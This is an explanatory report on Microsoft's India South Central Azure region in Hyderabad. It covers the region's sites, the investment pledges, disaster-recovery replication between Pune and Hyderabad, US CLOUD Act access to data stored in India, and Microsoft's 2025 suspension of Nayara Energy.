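# Microsoft's Fourth Indian Cloud Region, in Hyderabad

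## What Microsoft opened in Hyderabad

India South Central is a group of data centres in and around Hyderabad, the capital of the southern Indian state of Telangana. Microsoft opened it to customers on 6 August 2026, as its fourth cloud region in India after Pune, Chennai and Mumbai. The company, the national government and the state government present the region as a way to bring computing closer to the data that Indians produce. Critics say that it deepens India's reliance on an American company, or that nearby villages and taxpayers bear part of the burden. Much of the argument depends on facts about size, place and money, some of which are harder to establish than the press coverage suggests.

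### Regions, zones and megawatts

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling equipment and network lines that keep them running. Cloud companies rent out these computers over the internet, and Microsoft's cloud business is called Azure. A bank that uses Azure does not own the computers its software runs on, but it chooses roughly where they are by picking a cloud region, which is a group of data centres in one area. In its announcement of the opening, Microsoft (2026) counts more than 80 regions and over 500 data centres worldwide, or about six data centres per region.

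Some regions have availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network, so a fire or power failure in one zone should leave the others running. India South Central has three zones. A customer who runs copies of a payment system in two of them can keep it running if one fails.

Zones help less against an earthquake or flood that hits the whole area. To prepare for such events, banks keep a second copy of their systems in another region, far enough away to take over, which is called disaster recovery. HDFC Bank, one of the four early customers Microsoft names, wants to use Hyderabad for this purpose alongside the systems it already runs in Pune. The other three are Adani Group, the lender Bajaj and the payments company PB Pay.

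Hyperscalers are companies that run cloud data centres on a very large scale, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The industry compares their sites by electrical power because floor area and the number of buildings are poor guides to how much computing a site can do. IT load is the power available to the computers, measured in megawatts and excluding cooling and losses. A hall of densely packed AI chips can have many times the IT load of a hall of the same size filled with ordinary servers. Microsoft's announcement does not include an IT load for Hyderabad.

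### From the plan to the launch

Microsoft's first three Indian regions all date from 2015: Central India in Pune, South India in Chennai and West India in Mumbai. In its post on the opening, Microsoft described itself as the first public cloud provider to operate from India. It added availability zones to the Pune region in December 2021.

By then Microsoft was already preparing a fourth region. In July 2021 Telangana Today's *Is Microsoft setting up a data centre in Hyderabad?* (2021) cited unnamed sources for an investment of Rs 15,000 crore (150 billion rupees) and reported that the company had picked out land. On 7 March 2022 Microsoft (2022) officially announced its "intent to establish" a region in Hyderabad, but its release did not say how much it would invest. The state's IT minister, K.T. Rama Rao, gave the figure of Rs 15,000 crore, spread over 15 years, according to WebJosh's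 *Microsoft India to make Hyderabad its largest datacentre region*. That was about $2 billion at the exchange rate Microsoft's release used for another figure.

Microsoft first aimed to open the region in 2025, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Microsoft India to set up its largest data centre region in Hyderabad*. By 2023 the plan had grown from three data centres to six, according to Telangana Today's *Microsoft to expand Data Centres in Hyderabad* (2023). A later state minister, D. Sridhar Babu, pressed the company to finish by 2025, according to The Siasat Daily's *IT min asks Microsoft to finish expansion of data centres by 2025*. Microsoft missed that date by at least seven months. It did meet a later target, given in December 2025, of starting in mid-2026. The description of the region as arriving "on schedule" in The Next Web's *Microsoft brings its fourth Indian cloud region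 online in Hyderabad* (2026) is true only of that later target.

The region launched on 6 August, when Microsoft declared general availability, the point at which any customer can use a region under normal terms. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Unveils Its Biggest India Data Center Hub Amid AI Boom* (2026), a Reuters story, gives that date. Other reports date the opening to two September ceremonies, neither of which changed what a customer could buy. Rediff's *Microsoft Expands India Footprint With New Hyderabad Cloud Region* (2026) says the company "formally" launched the region on 21 September, and notes that customers had had access since August. Rediff's *Microsoft Unveils Fourth Cloud Region In India, Bolstering Telangana's Tech Ambitions* (2026) reports that Sridhar Babu inaugurated it on 24 September at Chandanvelly, one of the sites.

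Even then, Hyderabad did not offer every Azure service. Microsoft's announcement covers "eligible" services, with others to follow over time. The Next Web rightly treats the opening of a region and the arrival of every service in it as separate milestones. A bank whose system depends on a missing service has to wait until that service is available there.

### The three sites

In 2022 ThePrint's *Telangana govt, Microsoft to set up firm's largest data centre region*, an agency report, named the sites as Chandanvelly, Ellikatta and Kottur. According to Land Conflict Watch's *Data Centre and Dispossession*, an entry in a database of Indian land disputes, the land records list Chandanvelly, Shadnagar and Mekaguda. The two lists almost certainly refer to the same three places.

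Chandanvelly is on both lists. Ellikatta, more often spelled Elikatta, is a village close to the town of Shadnagar, and Baxtel's data centre directory describes the location that way in its entry *AdaniConneX Hyderabad*. Reports of a land sale also link the two places. Hindustan Times' *Microsoft buys 48-acre land parcel in Hyderabad* placed a Rs 267 crore purchase in Elikatta, and Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft acquires more land in Hyderabad, India, could launch data center region* named the seller as Sai Balaji Developers. ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Expands Data Center Footprint in Hyderabad with New 40-Acre Purchase* (2024) gives the same price and seller, but describes the land as 40 acres in the "Kothur-Shadnagar area". The reports very likely describe the same deal.

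The match between Kottur and Mekaguda rests on elimination. Both lists describe the Rs 15,000 crore plan and have three entries, and these are the only two names left. ETV Bharat's label supports the match slightly, since it places Kothur, another spelling of Kottur, in the same neighbourhood as Shadnagar.

The table lists the names alongside the land. The acreages for the original plan come from Land Conflict Watch, the state of the buildings from Baxtel, and the details of the second plot at Mekaguda from The Realty Today's *Microsoft India Acquires 25-Acre Land Parcel Near Hyderabad for Over ₹181 Crore*.

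| Site | Other name in use | Land for the 2022 plan | Other land or buildings | State of the buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandanvelly | none | 52 acres | none reported | operational, built 2026 |
| Elikatta | Shadnagar | 41 acres | 48 acres; a building leased from AdaniConneX | leased building operational |
| Mekaguda | Kottur or Kothur | 22 acres | 25 acres | under construction |

Microsoft's announcements do not match zones to villages, and the last column of the table gives reason to doubt that the three sites are the three availability zones. The Baxtel directory lists Mekaguda, where residents have gone to court over alleged encroachment and dumping, as unfinished. The directory may be out of date, since another version of its Chandanvelly page also lists that campus as under construction. But if Mekaguda was not ready in August, the three zones cannot be three finished campuses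 of Microsoft's own, and Microsoft may be using leased space to make up the difference.

Microsoft leases a building in Elikatta that AdaniConneX, a joint venture between Adani Group and the data centre company EdgeConneX, built in 2024. Adani is also one of the region's first customers. The lease might explain why Microsoft's December 2025 announcement listed its "existing operational" regions as Chennai, Hyderabad and Pune, eight months before Hyderabad opened and without Mumbai. A mistake is at least as likely, since the 2022 and 2026 lists both include Mumbai.

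Elikatta and Chandanvelly are about nine miles apart, going by the directory's distances. That is far enough to keep a local fire or a failed substation from taking out both sites. One severe flood could still reach both, which is why HDFC Bank pairs Hyderabad with Pune. One of Amazon's data centres is less than a mile and a half from Microsoft's Chandanvelly campus.

### What the $20.5 billion covers

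Most reports of the launch mention $20.5 billion, which is the sum of two pledges for the whole of India. Microsoft announced the first, $3 billion, in January 2025; DW describes it as two years of spending on cloud and AI infrastructure, including new data centres, and on training. The second, $17.5 billion, followed in December 2025 and runs from 2026 to 2029. It pays for buildings and chips, but Microsoft also lists training programmes and "ongoing operations" among its uses. Those operations include a workforce of more than 22,000 people across several cities.

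Microsoft did not specify Hyderabad's share of either pledge, so the region's cost cannot be calculated from them. The closest figure is still the minister's Rs 15,000 crore, about a tenth of the $20.5 billion. It is a weak guide because it covered 15 years and dates from before Microsoft added three more data centres to the plan.

Microsoft was building the Hyderabad region well before it pledged the $17.5 billion, so it is hard to accept The Next Web's description of the region as "the first delivery" against that pledge. Microsoft bought its first land at Mekaguda in March 2022. By July 2024 the building there was 70 percent complete, according to company figures in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft's Mekaguda data center allegedly harms environment, endangers local livelihoods* (2024). That was about six months before the smaller pledge and 17 months before the larger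 one. Microsoft (2025) reported in an October 2025 fact sheet that it was building three data centres around Hyderabad. When it made the $17.5 billion pledge two months later, it was already promising to open the region in mid-2026.

The new pledge may still have paid for some of the region's equipment. Servers and AI chips are expensive and go in late, and any that Microsoft installed between January and August 2026 were bought in a year that the new pledge covers. But the $3 billion pledge also ran to the end of 2026, so the same servers could count against either, and Microsoft has not said which. Microsoft's wording is looser than The Next Web's. Puneet Chandok, who heads Microsoft in India and South Asia, described the region as "backed by" the full $20.5 billion.

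The region opened in the first year of the $17.5 billion programme, and some of the programme's money may have gone into it, but the region would very probably have opened without it. The pledge matters more for what Microsoft builds next, and capacity ordered after December 2025 would be a better test of it.

### The claim to the largest presence

Microsoft says its four regions give it "the largest hyperscale cloud presence in the country". In its announcement, it supports this claim by listing the regions, in Pune, Chennai, Mumbai and Hyderabad, and two data centres it runs with Jio, Mukesh Ambani's telecoms company. It doesn't give its capacity in megawatts or its number of servers, or compare itself with a named rival.

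The number of regions is a weak measure of size, because a region can be a single modest site or a cluster of large campuses. Microsoft's record gives some reason to think it had another measure in mind. It had operated three Indian regions since 2015, yet in December 2025 it still said that it "will have" the largest presence once Hyderabad opened. A rival may have had as many regions until then, or Microsoft may have been comparing capacity, in which case it has the figures but has not published them.

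Amazon ranks ahead of Microsoft when the measure is money instead. In December 2025 Amazon pledged more than $35 billion for India by 2030, on top of $40 billion already invested, according to Construction Review Online (2025). Microsoft's two pledges total well under $35 billion. In 2022 the Telangana government also counted Amazon's data centres as a larger foreign investment in the state than Microsoft's. These figures don't show that Amazon has more capacity in India today, because the pledges run over different years, cover different things and don't measure working capacity.

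Some of the coverage went further than Microsoft did. The Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle opens with Microsoft "cementing its position" as India's largest cloud-computing provider, a business claim that would need revenue or market-share figures to support it. Microsoft's announcement gives only "double-digit growth" for Azure in India, which doesn't show how Microsoft ranks against other providers.

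In 2022 Anant Maheshwari, then president of Microsoft India, told reporters that the Hyderabad region would become the company's largest in the country, but not "from Day 1". By December 2025 Microsoft was describing it as its largest Indian region, "roughly equivalent in size to two Eden Gardens stadiums", after the cricket ground in Kolkata. The comparison gives the region's area, but not how much of that area held working computers in August 2026. Microsoft did not repeat the claim about the region's own size in its announcement of the opening. Maheshwari's caution may still apply, because Hyderabad could be the largest of the four regions by area and still be some way from the largest in IT load.

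## Why Microsoft and the Indian governments say the region matters

Supporters of the Hyderabad region begin their case with companies' shift from testing AI to using it in daily operations. A bank testing a chatbot can use a few hundred sample records on computers anywhere in the world, and an afternoon's outage harms nobody. Once the chatbot answers customers all day, it reads live account records, and an outage cuts off a service people rely on. Microsoft says Indian firms are now making this shift and need more computing inside India, with better protection against failure, to complete it.

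### From trials to daily use

In the announcement of the opening, Puneet Chandok said the question Microsoft hears most often is how to get from experiments with AI to lasting business value. Chandok said this takes "trusted infrastructure close to where data lives, teams work and decisions are made".

Distance makes some work harder. Copying a petabyte of records (a million gigabytes) over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes more than nine days, so a firm with large archives may find it easier to run its computing near the data. When software looks up dozens of records one after another, a long cable delays each lookup. Indian firms also have until May 2027 to comply with a new data protection law, as Chandok pointed out in an interview for Business Standard's *India set for major data centre push in 5-6 years* (2026).

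At a launch event in September, Chandok said that India produces about 20 percent of the world's data but has only 3 percent of its data centre capacity, and called the difference "the largest opportunity of the decade". Chandok expects India's capacity to grow from about 2 GW today to 12 to 14 GW by 2035, according to Prokerala's *Microsoft launches 4th cloud region in India*, a story from the news agency IANS. Chandok thinks there is already plenty of demand for AI services and that the hard part is building enough infrastructure to meet it.

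The forecast implies growth of 22 to 24 percent a year for nine years. Chandok also told Business Standard that India will build more than 70 percent of its capacity in the next five or six years. If today's 2 GW is the other 30 percent, total capacity would be just under 7 GW in the early 2030s. It would then have to double in three or four years to reach the 2035 forecast.

In its announcement, Microsoft supports the claim of strong demand with a forecast from IDC, a market research company. William Lee, a research director there, expects Indian spending on public cloud services to grow 22.2 percent a year and reach $45.7 billion by 2030. That rate implies spending of about $17 billion in 2025. Lee expects AI spending to grow twice as fast. Over five years, AI spending would then increase about sixfold, while cloud spending as a whole would nearly triple.

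IDC's forecast covers the whole market, including what customers will pay Amazon, Google and others. It counts spending by where the customers are, and an Indian company can spend its cloud budget on computers in Singapore. The forecast supports the view that cloud providers will need more computing capacity for Indian customers, but it does not measure how much of that capacity has to be in Hyderabad. Lee's endorsement of the region comes from a statement in Microsoft's own press release.

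The evidence that firms have moved past trials is weaker. Microsoft reports that more than 90 percent of the companies in the NIFTY 100, an index of large Indian firms, use Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. Four IT services companies, Infosys, TCS, Wipro and LTM, have together signed up for more than 400,000 seats, which is a large number for a trial. But a seat is a licence for one employee, who may use it often or rarely, and a company with a few dozen seats counts towards the 90 percent just as Infosys does. The figures show that big Indian firms are buying AI tools, but they are weaker evidence that these firms now run important parts of their business on them.

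### A hub for other countries

Microsoft also has customers outside India in mind. Chandok told Business Standard that the company has designated Hyderabad a strategic hub for Asia and the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, had made the broader argument in February in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026). They wrote that people in the Global North use AI at roughly twice the rate of people in the Global South, and that the divide is widening. They said Microsoft was on pace to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring AI to the Global South.

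India is a reasonable place for such a hub. According to Microsoft's *Azure regions list*, India was the only country in South Asia with Azure regions in June 2026, so an Azure customer in Bangladesh or Sri Lanka had to use computers abroad in any case. The advantage is smaller for customers further away, because Microsoft already had regions in Malaysia, Indonesia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, and many of the countries Smith and Crampton are concerned about are closer to one of those than to Hyderabad.

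The case for the hub is also in tension with the argument for nearness. Nairobi is about 5,000 km from Hyderabad, and a signal in a fibre-optic cable needs at least 50 milliseconds to go there and back. An AI model often takes a second or more to write an answer, so a user in Nairobi would hardly notice the delay. Likewise, an Indian firm would hardly notice if its chatbot ran in Singapore, about 3,300 km away. Both arguments can hold if they apply to different work. The hub can serve chatbots to distant users, while large archives and systems that make many small requests give Indian firms a better reason to want computers nearby.

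### What the governments hope to gain

The national government has linked Microsoft's investment to employment. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, appeared with the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, in New Delhi in December 2025, the week Microsoft made its $17.5 billion pledge. Microsoft planned to encourage its partners and customers to offer jobs through the government's NCS employment portal. The government has also granted a tax holiday to foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centres.

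Telangana wants much of the new capacity to be built there. At the inauguration in September, Sridhar Babu, the state's IT minister, argued that data centres add to strengths Hyderabad already has. In Rediff's *Microsoft Expands Cloud And AI Footprint With New Telangana Datacenter* (2026), he describes the state as bringing together "the infrastructure, talent, academia and innovation" for a global technology industry. Multinational companies run many of their engineering and back offices in Hyderabad, and the state hopes that these companies and the data centres will attract each other. The link is weaker than this suggests, because an engineer in Hyderabad could already use Azure computers in Pune.

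Telangana aims to have 5 GW of data centre capacity by 2029, with about $30 billion of potential investment. According to Rediff's other report of the same day, companies were operating a little more than 300 MW in the state and had another 2 GW under development. Reaching the target would therefore require about 17 times the current capacity in roughly three years. If companies finish everything now under development by 2029, the state will have less than half its target. Rediff's earlier version of the story gives a combined figure of more than 2.5 GW, which is still only about half the target.

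State officials have also given other numbers. In May The Tribune reported that Nikhil Chakravarthi, who heads the state's industries department, expected almost 5 GW by 2030, a year later than the date Sridhar Babu gave in September. TelecomLive's *Expecting almost 8-10 GW data centre capacity in and around Hyderabad* reported the hopes of the state's top energy official, Navin Mittal, and put installed capacity at close to 1 GW, which would be half of the 2 GW Chandok gives for all of India. 300 MW is more plausible, and the 1 GW figure may include unfinished sites.

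Telangana is very unlikely to meet its target of 5 GW by 2029. Boston Consulting Group expects all of India to have 6 to 8 GW by 2030, so the state would need to hold most of the country's capacity. The target is better evidence of the government's ambitions, and of how hard it will court companies like Microsoft, than of Hyderabad's future capacity. Microsoft has not published the region's IT load, so its contribution to the target is unknown.

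### A second region with zones

The benefit for disaster recovery is easier to identify. In 2021 DatacenterDynamics noted that Pune was the only one of Microsoft's three older Indian regions with availability zones, and this was still true in Microsoft's list of June 2026. A bank that ran its main systems in Pune could keep a second copy in Chennai, but if it had to switch to that copy, it would be relying on a region without zones, where a single fire or cooling failure could stop its systems again.

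Hyderabad gives Azure customers a second Indian region with three zones. HDFC Bank, which called Hyderabad its "dedicated DR region" (DR means disaster recovery) in Microsoft's announcement, can move there from Pune and still be protected if one zone fails. The region is open to any customer, so "dedicated" must refer to the bank's use of it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, opened a Hyderabad region with three zones in late 2022, so Indian companies willing to use Amazon have had this option for years. HDFC Bank also mentioned "cross-cloud resilience", which suggests that it already uses more than one provider.

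Zones have to be close together, so customers need a second region to protect against a disaster that covers a wide area. Microsoft usually places zones several kilometres apart and within 100 km of each other. It aims to place regions at least 300 miles (483 km) apart where geography allows, according to *Distance between Azure Zones*, an answer on its support forum. Pune and Hyderabad are about 500 km apart. Mumbai is only about 120 km from Pune, so it is a poor backup if a disaster covers western Maharashtra.

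### How the second copy keeps up

Banks plan for disasters by setting two limits. The recovery time objective is the longest a system may be down, and the recovery point objective is the most data, measured in time, that the bank can accept losing. If the recovery point objective is one minute, the bank may lose only data from the last minute before the disaster. How a bank copies its data mainly determines how close to zero this second limit can be. Microsoft's *What are redundancy, replication, and backup?* describes two methods of copying.

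In synchronous copying, the bank's software sends a payment to the main database, which records it and passes it on to the second copy. The main database reports it as complete only after the second copy confirms that it has also recorded the payment. Every completed payment therefore exists in both places and survives the loss of either one, but every payment has to wait for the confirmation.

In asynchronous copying, the main database records the payment, reports it complete immediately and sends it to the second copy a little later. The software no longer has to wait for a distant site. But the second copy is always somewhat behind, so if the main site is destroyed, any data not yet sent may be lost.

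The choice between them comes down to distance. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. A payment sent from Pune to Hyderabad and the confirmation sent back cover about 1,000 km between them:

1,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.005 seconds, or 5 milliseconds.

This is a minimum, because cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. According to the support forum answer, a round trip between zones in the same region takes under 2 milliseconds.

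A 5-millisecond delay can slow a busy database, even though no shopper would notice it, because some changes have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose thousands of customers are paying one large shop, and each payment changes the shop's balance. If every change has to wait 5 milliseconds for Hyderabad before the next can begin, the database can make at most 200 changes to that balance per second. Engineers can partly get around this limit by grouping payments. They also have to decide whether Pune should stop taking payments when the cable fails or continue without an up-to-date second copy.

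Companies usually copy data synchronously between nearby zones and asynchronously between distant regions. A bank that does this in Pune and Hyderabad loses no completed payments when one zone in Pune fails. If all of Pune fails, the bank loses whatever data Hyderabad had not yet received. If the bank handles 5,000 transactions a second (an illustrative figure, not HDFC Bank's) and Hyderabad's copy is 5 seconds behind, 25,000 transactions are at risk. The bank may be able to reconstruct many of them from the records of shops, card networks and other banks, or from the Pune machines if they survive. Until it does, some customers will see the wrong balance.

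The lag can be much longer than 5 seconds. When Azure's basic storage service copies data to another region, the second copy is typically less than 15 minutes behind, but Microsoft does not guarantee this. At the same rate, a 15-minute lag would cover 4.5 million transactions. Microsoft also warns that related files may not match after a disaster, because some reached the second region and others did not. For payments, a bank would therefore use a database with its own copying system and watch the lag closely.

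Neither method protects against mistakes or tampering. If an employee deletes a table of accounts in Pune, the system deletes it in Hyderabad too, and the same happens to records that an attacker scrambles. A bank therefore needs backups, which are dated copies that later changes do not affect. According to Microsoft, restoring from backups typically takes hours and loses hours of data. Recovery commonly takes minutes with a live second copy that takes over when the first fails.

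### Region pairs, and what is left to the customer

Some Azure services use region pairs, which are links that Microsoft sets up between two of its regions, to determine where a second copy goes. Microsoft's *What are Azure regions?* explains that customers cannot choose the pairs. The June 2026 list predates the Hyderabad opening and doesn't include it, but Microsoft's guide to region pairs now does. The pairing is one-way, since Hyderabad's pair is Pune but Pune's is still Chennai.

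HDFC Bank's main Azure systems are in Pune and it wants the second copy in Hyderabad, but services that follow the region pair will send their copies from Pune to Chennai. Microsoft doesn't let customers change that destination. The bank can still use Hyderabad for the many other services that copy between any two regions, but it has to select and configure them one at a time.

The table sorts some common cases, based on Microsoft's *Azure services that support multiple regions*. A virtual machine is a rented computer that shares its hardware with others, and Blob Storage is Azure's main service for storing files.

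| What a bank keeps in Pune | How it can copy this to Hyderabad | What follows the pair to Chennai |
|---|---|---|
| Azure SQL databases | failover groups | automatic backups |
| Virtual machines | Azure Site Recovery | nothing |
| Files in Blob Storage | object replication | geo-redundant copies |
| Shared drives in Azure Files | a method the bank builds itself | geo-redundant copies |
| Messages in Queue Storage | a method the bank builds itself | geo-redundant copies |

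The split's one advantage is that a bank could run its systems in Pune, keep a live second copy in Hyderabad and let its database backups go to Chennai, so that a single disaster is unlikely to reach all three. But the bank has to plan for this, or it may find during an emergency that its databases are in Hyderabad and the documents they refer to are in Chennai.

The pairing with Pune is more useful to customers who run their main systems in Hyderabad. They can copy their stored data across Hyderabad's three zones and then to Pune. The Pune copy stays in a single physical location, and customers can't read it before switching over to Pune unless they choose an option that allows it. Microsoft also tries not to update both regions in a pair at the same time, so a faulty update is less likely to break both.

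If one region in the pair fails, a customer's systems do not move to the other automatically. Microsoft tells customers to draw up their own recovery plans and not to count on the company to make the switch. It switches storage itself only in a catastrophe, after repeated attempts at recovery have failed. A bank, for example, has to decide who may declare a disaster and how staff will start its software in Hyderabad and redirect customers there. It also needs regular drills to find out whether the plan works. If managers take 20 minutes to decide and the systems take 10 minutes to switch, recovery takes at least half an hour, however fast the cables are.

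The bank also needs enough computers ready to take over. Microsoft gives the example of six web servers spread over three zones. If one zone fails, only four servers remain, so a site that needs six at busy times would need nine to be safe, three in each zone. Protection against the loss of a whole region costs more, because the second region must be able to carry the full load. A customer that rents those computers only after Pune fails may have to compete for them with every other customer from Pune. HDFC Bank cited Hyderabad's "ample capacity" as a benefit, and for this purpose spare capacity matters more than the number of zones. A bank also cannot switch a system to Hyderabad if the system needs a service not yet offered there.

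### Earthquakes

In its announcement, Microsoft describes the region's availability zones as having "a resilient design aligned to India's regulatory and seismic-zone requirements". India's building code divides the country into seismic zones by how strongly the ground is likely to shake, and requires stronger buildings where the hazard is higher. The code's 2002 map put Hyderabad in Zone II, the lowest of four levels, and Pune and Chennai in Zone III, one level higher.

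Microsoft's phrase literally means only that the buildings follow the code, as any new data centre in India should. It may also be meant for customers whose policies require a recovery site in a different seismic zone from the main one. On the 2002 map, Hyderabad is in a different zone from Pune, but Chennai is not. This condition is crude, because a seismic zone is a level of hazard rather than a single stretch of land. Two cities in the same zone can be too far apart for one earthquake to damage both, and neighbouring towns can be in different zones. The 500 km between Pune and Hyderabad protects a bank with sites in both more than the difference in zone does. Microsoft has not published how strong an earthquake the buildings can withstand.

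### The facts behind the case

The disaster recovery benefit is real and requires little more than three working zones, enough spare computers and the right services. The larger claims for the region hold only if India has much less computing capacity than its data and companies need, and if the region adds a substantial amount of computing for AI. Nearness and Indian control of data count in its favour only if customers' data and AI requests stay in India. The growth that Microsoft and Telangana are planning must also be possible with the water and electricity available around Hyderabad.

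## The objection that the region leaves India dependent on a US company

In its launch statement, Microsoft (2026) says the Hyderabad region strengthens India's foundation for "sovereign-ready" AI. Sovereignty means legal and practical control over data and computing, and critics reply that the region gives India only their location. Indian companies will keep their records on machines in Telangana, but Microsoft writes the software that runs there and controls the accounts through which customers reach it, just as it does in Singapore. For data in either place, Microsoft also has to obey US courts and has strong reasons to obey any other government where it does a lot of business.

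The objection combines three risks: a foreign government may demand data, Microsoft may cut off a customer, and India may keep renting computing that its own companies never learn to build. A remedy for one risk may not help with another. Encryption, for example, can keep a company's records from a US investigator, but it can't restore the company's access if Microsoft cuts it off.

### How a US warrant reaches a computer in Hyderabad

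Microsoft once fought the US government over this power. Prosecutors in a drugs case had a warrant for data that the company stored in Ireland, and in July 2016 a US appeals court held that the law did not oblige Microsoft to hand it over. Congress ended the dispute in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, by passing the *CLOUD Act* (2018), or the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act. Under the act, a provider must disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. PolicyRisk's *18 U.S.C. § 2713* shows the same wording in April 2026.

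Suppose US agents suspect an Indian exporter of defrauding American buyers, and the exporter keeps its e-mail and invoices in the Hyderabad region. The agents give a US judge a sworn statement explaining why they believe a crime took place and that the exporter's account holds evidence of it. If the judge finds probable cause, the judge signs a warrant describing the records they want. The agents serve the warrant on Microsoft in the United States, and Microsoft retrieves the records and hands them over. Microsoft may tell the exporter about the warrant unless a judge forbids it, which a judge can generally do for up to a year. The agents don't need the consent of an Indian court or official.

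The test is control, so it may not matter whether an Indian subsidiary owns the machines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), whether a company controls what its subsidiary holds depends on the facts of the case. An American parent whose engineers can access the data from abroad would struggle to argue that it has no control.

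The Justice Department maintains that the act gave investigators no new power, and that France, Ireland, Brazil and many other countries claim similar authority over data abroad. It rules out bulk collection and advises prosecutors to ask a business for its own data, where practical, before going to its cloud provider. This advice protects an Indian company less than an American one, because a US court may have no power over a company with no US business, making it easier for prosecutors to get the data from Microsoft. The department's assurances also concern criminal investigations, while US intelligence agencies have separate surveillance powers.

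Indian police have no equivalent way to get data quickly from US providers. The CLOUD Act allows the United States to sign agreements that let each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's providers. Britain and Australia have signed, but India had not when Srinivasan and Chhel wrote *India's Proposed Data Protection Law and an India-US Executive Agreement*. Without an agreement, a US provider may refuse to give foreign police the contents of messages for fear of breaking US law, even if the crime and everyone involved are in the police's own country. The police then have to send a request through the US authorities, which can take many months. A US agent with a warrant may therefore get an Indian customer's e-mail from Microsoft sooner than the police in Hyderabad can.

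### How a provider can contest an order

The lack of an agreement also puts Microsoft in a weaker position in court. Where an agreement exists, the CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow an order. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure could break the other country's law. The judge can grant the request only after finding that the customer is foreign, that disclosure would break that law, and that the interests of justice favour the change. The judge considers, among other things, how important the evidence is, what penalties the provider faces abroad and whether investigators could get the evidence another way. While the request is pending, the provider must preserve the records but normally does not have to produce them.

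For countries without an agreement, the act leaves the older case law in place. Bitkower and Orpett, two lawyers who analysed the act, describe this as falling back on "a more ambiguous savings clause". Microsoft would have to ask the judge to respect Indian law out of comity, the regard that one country's courts show for another country's laws. The judge would weigh American interests against Indian ones, but the act would not guarantee that Microsoft could withhold the records in the meantime. The argument is available only if an Indian law forbids the disclosure, because otherwise the two countries' laws don't conflict. Microsoft could still object on ordinary grounds, for example that a warrant is too broad.

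Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, was asked under oath at a French Senate hearing to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without explicit authorisation. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee that," according to It-daily's *Legal Director confirmed*. The Senate's *Convocation* (2025) lists the hearing for 10 June 2025, as part of an inquiry into public procurement, with Carniaux and Pierre Lagarde, Microsoft France's technical director for the public sector. The senators asked about data from schools and town halls that buy through UGAP, the central purchasing body, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

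ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes a plainer statement from the hearing: "If we are compelled, we provide the data". The executives also repeated Microsoft's promise to challenge US demands for European data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*. Their testimony shows the limits of that promise. Microsoft can delay or narrow an order, and sometimes defeat it, but will comply if it loses. The testimony is not evidence that Microsoft has handed over French records. The same US law applies to records in Hyderabad.

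### Keys that Microsoft does not hold

A warrant is much less useful if encryption prevents Microsoft from reading the records. The Justice Department says the CLOUD Act creates no new power to make providers decrypt data, although the Act does not stop them from helping. How well encryption protects the records therefore depends on who holds the keys.

Cloud companies routinely encrypt stored data, but they usually manage the keys themselves, so they can also decrypt it. For more control, a customer can use its own master key. The storage software encrypts each file with a separate key, then encrypts that key with the master key. If the customer keeps the master key on a device in its own building, Microsoft's machines can't unlock a file without that device, and an investigator who goes only to Microsoft gets encrypted files. Keeping the master key in a vault that Microsoft runs gives weaker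 protection, because the customer again relies on Microsoft to keep others out.

The data is more exposed while a computer is working on it. A bank's fraud software can't search encrypted payments, so the machine decrypts them and holds them in memory. Confidential computing protects them at this stage: the processor encrypts the memory that a program uses and shields it from whoever operates the machine. The bank's device releases a key only after checking a signed report from the processor of which software is running. The bank still has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually another American company.

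Both methods suit software that a customer runs itself. They are harder to apply to finished services such as e-mail, because Microsoft's programs have to read messages to sort and search them. The CLOUD Act also covers records about a customer, and neither method can hide all of these, because Microsoft needs some, such as billing details, to run the account.

Microsoft has promised more on this point in Europe than in India. According to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*, Microsoft tells European customers that they fully control encryption and that European staff control operations and access. When it introduced its Sovereign Public Cloud in India in December 2025, it listed ready-made set-ups with built-in compliance rules, along with tools to enforce a customer's policies. These tools can stop an employee from storing records in the wrong country, but they don't protect data from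 a warrant. The announcement does not mention customer-held keys, confidential computing or control by Indian staff. Azure sells the first two as general features, so an Indian bank may be able to add them if they are available in Hyderabad for the services it uses.

### The suspension of Nayara Energy

Microsoft can cut off a customer without any order from the US government, as it did to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025. Nayara, which is partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and about 7 percent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. On 18 July the European Union included Nayara in new sanctions against Russia. Microsoft then suspended its services to the company, although neither India nor the US had imposed the sanctions.

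The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported Nayara's complaint that Microsoft was blocking access to "its own data, proprietary tools, and products", for which it held paid-up licences. Its staff turned to the Indian company Rediff for basic e-mail, but according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*, Rediff could not recover the old messages and files stored with Microsoft. A company can replace its e-mail service quickly, but it can't replace its files unless it has a separate copy.

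Nayara sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in the Delhi High Court under a section of India's arbitration law that lets courts grant urgent protection while a contract dispute goes to arbitration. Nayara argued that neither Indian law nor its contract with Microsoft gave any basis for the suspension, according to LawChakra's *Nayara Energy Withdraws Case Against Microsoft After Sudden Suspension Sparks Legal Showdown*. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services just before the next hearing, on 30 July, and Nayara withdrew its petition.

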